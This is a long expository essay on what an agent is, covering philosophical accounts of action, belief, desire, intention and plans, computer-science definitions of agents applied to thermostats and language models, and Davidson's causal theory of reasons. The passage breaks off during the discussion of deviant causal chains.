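# What an agent is, and rational agency as coherence among actions, plans, intentions, beliefs and desires

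## The basic notions: action, belief, desire, intention and plan

An agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. People are the standard example. Animals, companies and computer programs are also candidates, and much of the philosophy of action is argument over which of them qualify and why. Decision theorists and programmers also use the word, though not all in the same sense.

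According to one long tradition, an agent is rational when its actions, decisions and plans fit together, both with each other and with what the agent believes and wants. This fit is usually called coherence. Philosophers use most of the ordinary words in this account more narrowly than other people do.

### Doing and happening

In the widest sense, anything that causes a change in something else has agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes before turning to narrower senses. The encyclopedia's *Action* gives examples that range from mere activity to intentional action. A fire is active when it burns a log. Ants that build a nest, or a cat that stalks a bird, act in a sense in which the fire does not. People who knit a sweater or protest against an injustice do so intentionally, and a tradition that goes back to Plato and Aristotle treats such acts as exercises of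 reason. Much of the dispute about agents is over where in this range agency begins.

A woman's arm might go up because she is hailing a taxi, because someone seizes her wrist and jerks it up, or because someone tickles her while she sleeps. The arm might follow the same path each time, but she acts only when she is hailing the taxi. In the other cases, something happens to her. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the arm's going up from her raising it. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already answered, roughly, that a desire or an act of will remains, and that it causes the movement. In modern causal theories of action, the causes are beliefs, desires and intentions. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, think the subtraction is a mistake because an action does not break down into a bare movement plus an extra ingredient.

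An action is something an agent does, rather than something that happens to it. It need not involve movement. In *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary for researchers from several disciplines, Haggard, Mele and colleagues count choosing and deciding as actions. They also include "reflex actions", meaning rapid, automatic responses to an outside event. Many philosophers would reject that term. If action depends on what an agent does intentionally, a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer is not an action, just as an arm being lifted by someone else is not.

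### Belief and desire

To believe something is to take it to be true, which is almost exactly how Mandelbaum and Ballarini define the word in *Belief* (2025). Belief in this sense requires less than everyday speech suggests, because it needs no creed, doubt or reflection. Someone who sits at a desk believes that the coffee mug is on it. A person can also believe something without thinking about it at the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, keeps believing it for several days without thinking about the subject, and then mentions it when a video on molluscs comes on.

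It is much harder to say what something needs inside it to have beliefs. One family of theories requires a stored representation that the believer uses. For example, a robot might store a sentence in machine language meaning that water is H2O. On this view, the sentence is a belief only if the robot also retrieves it when asked what water consists of and uses it when working out how to get something done. A rival family of theories focuses on the pattern of actual and possible behaviour and treats the inner machinery as secondary. Simple organisms are difficult cases for both. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, these steer the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske accepted that the magnets represent a direction but denied that the bacteria have full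 beliefs, because they lack a connected set of such systems and cannot learn by association. He thought that exactly how much more is needed for belief is largely a question about words.

Desire is familiar but hard to define. Wanting water, preferring mangoes to peaches and aiming at world conquest are all called desires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009), but it is not obvious that they are one kind of state. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, says that desires typically move people to act, give them urges, and dispose them to joy when they get what they want and to sorrow when they do not. Theorists disagree about which of these effects is essential. Some pick the tendency to act, some pick pleasure, and others hold that to desire a thing is to be open to learning from it as a reward. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by its role in combining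 with belief to produce action, without mentioning feelings. That account is the most useful for questions about coherence, because we can apply it to a company or a program without first settling whether it feels anything.

Belief and desire differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true or false and succeeds by matching the world, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied and succeeds when the world comes to match it. If a man believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none, he has made a mistake and should change his mind. If he only wanted there to be milk, he has made no mistake, and he may go to the shop to get some. Desires also vary in strength and compete with each other. A thirsty person who knows where the drinks are may stay on the couch, most likely because some other desire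 is stronger.

### Intention, decision and plan

A person can have a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, yet still not act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants clean teeth and believes that this requires a visit to the dentist, but does nothing about it for months. This person lacks an intention to go.

To intend something is to be settled on doing it, at least for the time being. Intentions and desires both favour an outcome and move the agent towards it, so the philosopher Michael Bratman groups them together as "pro-attitudes", but a desire can leave open what the agent will do. Mele, in *Free Will and Science*, imagines a person who wants to meet friends for lunch at noon and also wants to go to a class at noon. The person can reasonably want both but would be muddled to intend both while knowing that they clash, and normally settles the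 matter by deciding on one. People can also want things that they can't intend. A farmer can want rain tomorrow but can hardly intend it, because making it rain is not something the farmer can do.

Intention implies desire more reliably than desire implies intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most philosophers agree that whoever intends to do something also wants to do it, in a thin enough sense of "want". A man who visits a tiresome uncle out of duty may deny that he wants to go, since he doesn't look forward to the visit. But he wants to go in the thin sense, because he is trying to get there.

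The word "intention" covers three things. A person may intend now to write a book review next week, without having opened the book. A person may type a sentence with the further intention of finishing an article. And a person may do something intentionally on the spur of the moment, like waving an arm. Philosophers have argued for decades over which of these explains the others. The intention for the future matters most for coherence because it can exist long before any action, so it has time to become inconsistent with everything else the agent thinks.

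A decision is the event of forming an intention. It is momentary, though the intention may last for years, and it is distinct from the deliberation that leads up to it. Deciding what to do also differs from deciding that something is true, as a jury does. Many intentions begin without a decision. In Mele's example, Al unlocks his office door in the morning, as he always does, and intends to do so without having decided to. If he had heard a fight inside, he might have considered whether to open the door or walk away, and then he would have decided. Mele believes that people decide what to do only when they are somewhat uncertain about it. The lexicon he directed is a little looser. Hungry people who are offered their favourite meal or a banana may be said to choose the meal, even though they were never in doubt.

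Most philosophers of action think that deciding is something an agent does, rather than something that happens to the agent, as when someone else jerks up the agent's arm. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) defends this view but first raises a problem for it. When the basketball player Magic Johnson drove to the basket, a definite idea of the shot he meant to make guided his body. A few seconds earlier, he had decided not to take an open shot from further out. Before that decision he had, at most, an intention to decide what to do, which gives no guidance about which option to take. So it is unclear how he controlled the decision at the moment he made it. A minority, including Galen Strawson, conclude that most decisions are passive, the automatic end of a process of reasoning. Shepherd replies that control comes from skilled deliberation and the direction of attention. Defining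 a decision as an event is compatible with both views.

A plan, in the sense used here, is a set of connected intentions, and it is usually incomplete. Someone travelling to Guangzhou may settle on the flight in March and leave choosing the hotel until June. This use follows Bratman, who argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are planning creatures. They settle in advance what to do, sometimes choosing between options that attract them equally, and the resulting plans coordinate their conduct over time in a way that ordinary beliefs and desires do not. Intentions are typically elements of such plans. Haggard and colleagues instead use "plan" for the content of an intention, which is what the agent is settled on doing, whether bending a wrist or travelling from Tallahassee to Guangzhou. Bratman's use suits the topic better because a set of intentions can contain gaps and conflicts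 that cannot be seen in any one intention alone.

People often act spontaneously, from skill or strong feeling, so these definitions should not be read as stages that every action must pass through. The Brains Blog's *Which actions?* (2025) includes the complaint that philosophers have neglected such actions because they fit the belief-desire model badly. Some readers of the classical Daoist texts go further and find in them an ideal of action, wuwei, that is neither involuntary nor directed at a goal, and that is in some sense beyond reason. A theory of agency as planning describes one part of what agents do, though it is the part where questions of coherence are easiest to ask.

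### Being an agent and being a rational one

What makes something an agent is a different question from what makes an agent rational. Economists sometimes use "agent" to mean a rational agent, which obscures the familiar cases of agents who are irrational.

Irrational behaviour can still be action. A smoker who concludes that she ought to quit but decides to carry on is acting when she buys cigarettes and lights them. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, and the term would have no use if irrational behaviour could never be action. In a related debate, J. David Velleman argued that a person can fail to take part in behaviour that comes from motives the person disowns. Mele replied that such a person does take part, but defectively, which is different from not taking part at all.

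Good results can also come about without good agency. A man intends to skip breakfast, forgets about it, and so doesn't eat. His intention is fulfilled, but he did not skip breakfast intentionally. Someone who saw only that he didn't eat would credit him with resolve. So one cannot infer an agent's rationality from its results, or even from behaviour that looks sensible.

The two questions may still be connected. Some philosophers hold that a thing whose attitudes clashed badly enough would have no beliefs or intentions at all, and so would not be an agent. That is a substantial claim that needs an argument, so the definition of "agent" should not assume it.

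Lawyers use "agent" in a different sense, which is best set aside here. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, on which an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Someone who gardens alone for pleasure is an agent in the philosophers' sense but not the lawyers'.

### The courier

Suppose that a courier has a parcel for an address on an island. The courier may be a person, or it may be a program that directs a delivery vehicle. At nine in the morning its attitudes are these:

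- It wants the parcel to reach the address.
- It intends to deliver the parcel by noon.
- It believes that only the 10:15 ferry will get there in time.
- It does not intend to board the 10:15 ferry.

The courier also knows that nobody will carry it aboard, so to be on that ferry, it will have to set about boarding.

Nothing on the list is irrational on its own. The belief may be true, the delivery is a sensible thing to intend, and most people have no intention to board a particular ferry. The combination is a problem because the courier has settled on an end and sees exactly one way to reach it, but has not settled on taking that way. Philosophers call this a failure of means-end coherence.

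Small changes to the courier's attitudes would remove the fault. If the courier only wanted to deliver by noon, without intending to, it could skip the ferry and still be coherent, since everyone wants some things they don't intend to pursue. If it believed that a 10:45 ferry would also arrive in time, its plan would just be incomplete, and it could choose a ferry later. Adding a desire to board the 10:15 would not remove the fault, because the courier could want to board without intending to, just as a person can want clean teeth and never go to the dentist.

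The coherence of the courier's attitudes depends less on facts outside its head than one might expect. If the timetable changed last night and an 11:00 boat would do, the courier's belief is false, but its attitudes still clash. Or suppose the courier boards the 10:15 by mistake and the parcel arrives at 11:40. The customer is happy, but the courier was still incoherent at nine o'clock. It was also still an agent, since it collected the parcel, signed for it and went down to the harbour.

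The courier can resolve the clash by forming the intention to board, or by giving up on noon and telling the customer to expect the parcel in the evening. It can also revise its belief if it learns of another boat. Dropping the belief just because it is inconvenient would end the clash too, but would leave the courier worse informed. The clash itself does not determine which of these the courier should choose.

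The same fault can appear in a program's stored data: a goal, a timetable with one usable crossing, and a schedule with no entry for boarding. Even someone who doubts that a program believes or intends anything can see that the schedule lacks this step and predict that the ferry will leave at 10:15 without the parcel.

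## Agents as systems that sense and act, including computer programs

Computer scientists often define an agent by the input it receives and the actions it takes. By this definition, the program that directs the courier's delivery vehicle is an agent because it reads a timetable and sends commands to a motor. We can call it an agent without first deciding whether it believes or intends anything. However, it is difficult to keep the definition from covering every machine and program.

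### Russell and Norvig's definition

The best-known definition of this kind comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes as sensors and hands as actuators, and a robot may have cameras and motors. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets as input, and it acts by displaying output on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

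A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment, and a percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. The agent's choice can depend on the whole sequence but not on anything it hasn't perceived. So its behaviour amounts to a function from percept sequences to actions, which Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides that follows the book, writes as

f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all possible percept sequences and A is the set of actions. Russell and Norvig call f the agent function and distinguish it from the agent program, the code that computes f on a physical machine.

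One example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. A simple agent function for it is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Written as a table, this function has a row for every possible percept sequence, so it is infinite unless the sequences have a maximum length. Most of these sequences never occur, so the function also specifies what the agent would do in situations it never meets. A man who forgets his breakfast and a man who resolutely skips it may behave alike all morning, but their agent functions differ because only the second would refuse food if someone offered it.

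Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through. A rational agent picks the action that it can expect to maximise this score, given what it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designer built in. This is close to maximising expected utility in decision theory. The vacuum cleaner's simple rule is rational if the machine earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, clean squares stay clean, and the layout is known in advance. If the machine also loses a point for every move, the same rule is irrational, because it keeps the machine moving back and forth between two clean squares. If the designer instead rewards the amount of dirt collected, a rational machine will dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again.

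Under this definition, whether an action is rational depends on its expected results, not its actual ones. In Russell and Norvig's example, a pedestrian acts rationally in crossing an empty street to greet a friend, even though a cargo door falls off an airliner and kills the pedestrian on the way.

This idea of rationality differs from coherence because the standard comes from outside the agent, usually from its designer. The vacuum cleaner can meet it with a one-line rule, without any beliefs or intentions that might conflict. The courier who stays on the quay at 10:15 fails the coherence standard because its attitudes conflict, and fails this one because staying has a worse expected result than boarding.

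### Whether every program is an agent

Russell and Norvig know that their definition is wide. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a strict division between agents and everything else. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence* also uses the term broadly, so broadly that a fire burning a log would also count. It lists worms, thermostats, aeroplanes, companies and countries as agents, and even mentions wind and rain eroding a landscape as agents of a sort, though arguably not computational ones.

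Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, seek a definition that distinguishes agents from ordinary programs. They object that Russell and Norvig's definition can cover every program. Any program qualifies if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. To distinguish agents from other programs, one has to restrict what counts as an environment, as sensing or as acting.

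They looked at about a dozen definitions then in use and kept trying them on a payroll program, which nobody would naturally call an agent. Several definitions failed to exclude it clearly. IBM's, for example, required "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program would have that if it called itself on a certain day of the month. Their own definition of an autonomous agent has five parts:

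- It is situated in an environment and is part of it. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on where it is. A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.
- It senses that environment and acts on it, and needs nobody else to feed it input or to interpret its output.
- It does this over time. A software agent typically keeps running until it stops itself.
- It pursues its own agenda. Evolved drives count, and so do goals that a designer has built in.
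- Its actions affect what it senses later.

The payroll program fails the last of these requirements because its output does not normally change what it reads later. It also fails to act over time, since it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. Neither reason is quite conclusive. A payroll program that carries forward each employee's tax total reads something it wrote a month earlier, so only the long gaps between runs keep it from counting as an agent.

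An ordinary spell checker, which a writer runs on a document, typically doesn't qualify as an agent, for the same two reasons. But Franklin and Graesser think a spell checker that corrects words as the writer types might well be an agent. It runs continuously, and each correction changes the text it checks next. The two programs may do the same job with the same dictionary, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a program is an agent.

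A thermostat meets every requirement of Franklin and Graesser's definition. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off all winter, which changes the temperature it will sense next. It also counts as having an agenda, because Franklin and Graesser accept goals that come from a designer, and someone designed the thermostat to hold a temperature. A bacterium qualifies without a designer, because its drives evolved. Franklin and Graesser accept the thermostat as an agent, commenting, "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." They admit that their class of agents is too large to be useful as it stands, and suggest defining smaller classes by adding properties such as learning or mobility.

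Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, set out four properties that people generally have in mind when they call a computer system an agent. Autonomy means that the system operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time. Pro-activeness means that it also takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

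These four properties exclude a thermostat, which counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. A thermostat is reactive and, in a small way, autonomous, but it doesn't communicate with other agents or take initiative. It is strange to require social ability, though, because a robot can act as well alone as in a crowd. Jennings and Wooldridge later gave a shorter definition without that requirement, in which an agent is a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. The thermostat seems to qualify as an agent under this definition.

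Wooldridge and Jennings called their four properties the weak notion of agency. On the stronger notion, common among researchers in artificial intelligence, an agent is also a system that people describe or build in mental terms, such as a program built from beliefs, desires and intentions. They doubted that disagreement about terminology mattered much, but warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term.

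### Systems with norms of their own

All these definitions use words like "sense", "act" and "goal" without explaining what makes them apply to a system. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, regard this as the central fault. They argue that understanding agency means understanding action, so a definition of agency cannot take action for granted. They propose three conditions for agency, which are each necessary and together sufficient.

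Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer together as a "workplace", but nothing in those objects makes them one system. If identity always depended on an observer, the observer's own identity would depend on another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it continually produces the chemical network and the membrane that separate it from everything else.

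The agent must also be the source of its activity, a condition that Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They consider two ways to make this exact and find both wanting. One is to ask where the energy comes from, but a gliding bird acts even though the wind carries it. The other is to look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes around it. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the top. So Barandiaran and colleagues turn to a weaker idea, modulation. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that constrain how they interact. Then

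dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

These two equations are symmetrical, since each state changes in a way that depends on both. A third equation breaks the symmetry:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Over some interval T, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, under which it interacts with the world. For example, a cliff diver's leg muscles push the diver off solid ground and into free fall. Gravity causes nearly all the motion after that, but the diver started the fall.

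The remaining condition, normativity, requires that a goal or norm of the system's own guide its activity, so that the activity can succeed or fail. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the other two conditions, since they come from a well-defined individual who is the source of the movement, but they are not actions because no norm of the person's directs them. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it produces itself, drives its own movement, and needs the food to keep its chemistry from running down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its dealings with the environment by norms that follow from what it needs to continue. They do not require an agent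 to be alive, so a self-sustaining network of habits could qualify in principle.

A thermostat is probably not an agent, though it comes close to being a source of activity, since it changes the conditions in a room by switching the heating. Its parts do not produce or repair one another, and it can sit unused all summer without falling apart. The parts make up one device because people have a use for it. The householder also sets its norm. If they choose 20 degrees and the boiler breaks, leaving the room at 12, that is bad for the householder but not for the thermostat. Barandiaran (2025) describes the general contrast in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, saying that in agents goals take the place of equilibria. The thermostat keeps the room near an equilibrium, but the goal is the householder's.

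The verdict depends on how strictly one interprets "its own norm". People often adopt goals from employers and custom. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, provided that the individual internalises the norm and that success or failure then affects the individual. An engineer may still find the condition too demanding, because knowing a warehouse robot's goal is enough to predict what it will do next, whoever chose that goal. The strict condition makes more sense in a theory of how goals could arise in nature, which Barandiaran and colleagues were trying to develop.

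### A language model that answers once, and one in a loop

A language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time. Before adding each fragment, it processes the whole text so far, including what it has just written. Suppose someone asks a model how to get a parcel to an island by noon, and it answers once, recommending the 10:15 ferry. For Russell and Norvig, the question is a percept and the answer is an action, so the model is an agent. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, the model, like the payroll program, is not an agent, because it produces its output and then does nothing until the next call. Its own words do affect its later input while it writes, but they change only its draft, not the ferry, the parcel or the booking system. The model also lacks the initiative that Wooldridge and Jennings require.

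The same model can also run in a loop. A surrounding program gives it the goal of delivering the parcel, carries out the commands it writes, adds the results to the text, and calls the model again. The system can look up the timetable, book the crossing, read the confirmation and save notes in a file for the next day. It meets all of Franklin and Graesser's requirements. Its environment consists of files and websites, it works over time on a goal that a user supplied, and its booking changes what it will find when it next checks the timetable. It also has Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties, at least while it is working on a task. Since the model itself may not have changed, it makes little sense to ask whether a language model is an agent without saying what system it is part of.

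Neither system meets the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) liken the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide him. Engineers compensate by adding longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and teams of models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that, with these additions, somewhat more of the activity originates in the system, so it partly meets the condition of asymmetry. But people still build and maintain it, and its goals come from its training and its users. The hardware runs the same way whether or not the model is processing anything.

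Barandiaran and Almendros also note that models do not recognise their own mistakes unless prompted to look. This evidence is weaker than the rest because, as they acknowledge, developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their main argument concerns where the goals come from, so better performance would not answer it. A reader who rejects their starting point can reject the conclusion, and Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models comfortably count as agents on a computational theory of mind, which identifies thinking with drawing inferences from representations.

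The table below compares the verdicts. Franklin and Graesser judged the first five cases in their column. Barandiaran and his co-authors judged the bacterium and the language models in the last column. The other entries come from applying each definition's wording to the case.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings, four properties | Barandiaran and colleagues |
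|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Yes, on a loose reading | No: runs once, and its output doesn't affect its later input | No: takes no initiative | No: identity and norms come from people |
| Spell checker run on command | Yes, on a loose reading | No, for the same reasons | No: takes no initiative | No |
| Spell checker that corrects during typing | Yes | Probably | Doubtful: responds but hardly initiates | No |
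| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No: neither communicates nor initiates | Probably not |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Does not apply: computer systems only | Yes |
| Language model that answers once | Yes | No: stops after answering | No: takes no initiative | No |
| Language model in a loop with tools and memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, during a task | No: only partly the source of its activity, with no norms of its own |

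### Proposals to narrow, grade or replace the word

Companies now sell looped systems of this kind as "AI agents", and Wooldridge and Jennings's worry that "agent" would become a noise word has come true. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, points to two papers from the same conference. In one, the agents are language models that work together on medical decisions. In the other, they learn by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Benchmarks for agents differ in the same way because their makers have different ideas of what they are testing.

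Bent would set three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through planning in several steps, and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep a representation of the environment's state from one interaction to the next. These requirements exclude basic chatbots, purely reactive systems, models that treat every input afresh, and thermostats, which do not plan. Bent would then grade the remaining systems on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, complexity of goals, and coherence over time. The scheme is not entirely consistent, because its lowest grade of interaction includes a factory robot that follows set routines, and it's hard to see how such a robot could meet the planning requirement.

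Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent more narrowly, as a computational entity with a goal, a memory, an interface to an environment, and a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the system is running. Foster distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from an ordinary process, which executes a program. The definition excludes a language model without memory and a robot on a predefined path. It also excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a specified state by applying corrections that a developer wrote beforehand, because its policy is fixed. Franklin and Graesser would presumably have counted the operator as an agent, since it runs continuously, acts without prompting and changes what it will later observe.

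But every program's policy is fixed in a sense. Foster acknowledges that a language model is an unchanging function once trained, and Russell and Norvig's agent function would describe the operator and the looped model in the same form. The difference must lie in what the designers specified. Whoever wrote the operator decided what it should do in each kind of situation. Nobody did that for the model that books a ferry, or gave it a complete description of what each of its tools would do. Foster treats this difference as a matter of degree, with fixed procedures at one end, conventional planning programs in between, and today's looped models at the other.

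Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an agent needs five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in its situation. A system that wholly lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Even a system with a model, memory, tools and a planner fails to qualify if nothing in it can tell when a stored fact has become important. A system that acts only on request can still qualify. Ferreira's theory is mostly about systems that exceed this minimum, such as an assistant that notices a health alert and a work emergency together and decides which to raise first. The capacity to weigh what matters is the hardest of the five to check from outside, and Ferreira offers a framework for evaluating it but no experiments.

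Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents broadly, as software systems that include an AI model and act in an environment. This excludes a simple thermostat but includes most current AI software. They define five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. Because developers can choose how often a system must ask, they treat autonomy as a design decision rather than an automatic result of greater ability.

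Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, grade systems on eight dimensions, with levels that start at "non-agentic". Their example of a non-agentic system is an analytical tool that runs only when a person starts it. They borrow the normativity condition from Barandiaran and colleagues but take it to mean only that goals guide the system's behaviour. On that reading, large language models satisfy the condition even though users set the goals. Barandiaran and Almendros apply the original condition to large language models and conclude that they do not satisfy it. The disagreement is about whether goals set by users are enough, and hardly at all about what the models do.

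Barandiaran and Almendros would rather not call these programs agents. They reserve "action" and "agent" for systems that set their own norms, and describe machines as automata that carry out "operations". They use "task" as a neutral word for something that a person or a machine could do. They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", because it converses and because it stands between its users and the vast body of human writing it was trained on. The name suits a chat program better than a system that books ferries and reroutes parcels overnight. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a machine that can hold a conversation can also take orders in ordinary language, and in a loop it can give those orders to itself.

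## Agents as beings that act for reasons

Most philosophers of action begin with a person who does something for a reason, rather than with what a thermostat or a bacterium lacks. They explain other actions by their connection to actions done for reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essays of the 1960s and 1970s established this approach, though neither philosopher was trying to define an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Anscombe did not use the word "agency" in her book, and Davidson always assumed that agency is essentially intentional action. Their account of action still yields a definition of an agent as a being that can act intentionally.

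### Intentional under a description

A woman comes home at night, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. She also alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. Alerting him is something she does, though she doesn't mean to. Davidson explains that flipping the switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and alerting the burglar are all descriptions of one event, a movement of her hand. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Her movement is intentional under the description "turning on the light", so it is an action, even when described as alerting the burglar.

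Someone who alerts a burglar by sneezing does not act, because the sneeze is not intentional under any description. A courier who boards the 10:15 ferry by mistake does act, because she walks up the gangway intentionally, even though she does not intentionally catch the 10:15. Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way the description of an action can stretch to include more and more of its consequences. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

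Anscombe proposed asking the agent "Why?" to find out under which descriptions an action is intentional. In her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water. Asked why again, he says he is poisoning the people in the house, because the water contains poison and he wants them dead to bring about world peace. His answers order the descriptions from means to end. If he replied to one of the questions that he wasn't aware he was doing that, his action would not be intentional under that description.

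Anscombe argued that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Davidson disagreed. In his example, someone who presses hard on a form to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it does, that person has made ten copies intentionally. Davidson explained intentional action by its causes rather than by the agent's knowledge, and most later work followed him.

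Alvin Goldman instead counted four actions, one for each property the woman exemplifies. On his view, alerting the burglar is her action because her intentional action of turning on the light generated it. Others treat the smaller actions as parts of the larger ones. On each of these views she has acted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that little else in the philosophy of action depends on how one counts actions.

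Anscombe and the early Davidson held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Following Aristotle, they described the reason as a short piece of reasoning, with one premise about the goal and another about how to reach it. Most philosophers now accept a weaker claim, that when people act intentionally, they typically act for a reason.

### Reasons as causes

This leaves open how a reason is related to the action it explains. When Davidson began writing on the subject, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that a reason makes an action intelligible without causing it. Lepore and Ludwig recount that Davidson, speaking at the American Philosophical Association in 1963, argued that a reason both makes an action intelligible and causes it. His view, with later additions, became the standard theory.

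Suppose that Larry goes to Gus the barber. According to the standard theory, he does so intentionally, and for a reason, if:

1. He wants a haircut.
2. He believes that going to Gus is a way to get one.
3. This desire and belief make going there reasonable from his point of view.
4. They cause him to go.
5. They cause it in the right way.

"Reasonable" here means only that Larry thinks there is something to be said for going. The poisoner at the pump meets the same condition. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, states the general claim more exactly. If an agent A does φ intentionally, then for some property F, A favours actions that are F, A believes that doing φ would be F, and this attitude and belief cause A to do φ. Davidson's 1963 paper gave necessary conditions for intentional action but did not claim they were sufficient. Many later versions add an intention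 between the belief-desire pair and the movement, because Bratman and others persuaded most philosophers that intentions are states in their own right.

Davidson's main argument for the causal condition relies on the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Suppose Larry also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, but went only for the haircut. Each desire, with its matching belief, would justify the trip, so justification can't explain which reason he acted on. Davidson thought the only possible difference was that the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused Larry to go, and the desire for soda did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find some other meaning for "because" in "he went because he wanted a haircut".

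A. I. Melden argued that the connection between a reason and an action could not be causal, because causes and effects must be logically independent. A movement counts as intentionally signalling a turn only if the driver meant to signal one, so, he argued, the desire and the action are logically connected. Davidson replied that Melden had confused events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still distinct.

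Philosophers who explain actions by their goals have a better answer. In an example from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, so she ate it for her health. They hold that such facts about what she would have done rest on her purposes, not on causes inside her. This works for Mary, but it is less clear what to say when someone has a second reason that they didn't act on. Suppose Larry went to Gus's only for a haircut, but would have gone for the soda if he hadn't needed the haircut. Then he would have gone even without the reason he acted on. One could look at finer details, such as whether he would leave if he found that Gus was selling soda but not cutting hair. The causal theorist will then ask what makes those details true. As Speaks notes, Davidson's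 case rests mainly on the lack of a real alternative, so it is only as strong as the objections to each rival.

People can also be wrong about which of their reasons led them to act. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the ones they acted on. Davidson's distinction allows for this, since a person can have a reason and cite it sincerely even though it had no effect. The experiments therefore don't show that ordinary explanations by reasons are never causal, a conclusion that some readers drew and Nisbett and Wilson rejected.

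### Deviant causal chains

The fifth condition, that the reason must cause the action in the right way, has raised the most problems for the theory. Davidson himself gave the best-known example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens, and the man falls. The desire and belief would make letting go reasonable from the climber's point of view, and they caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally, or act at all.

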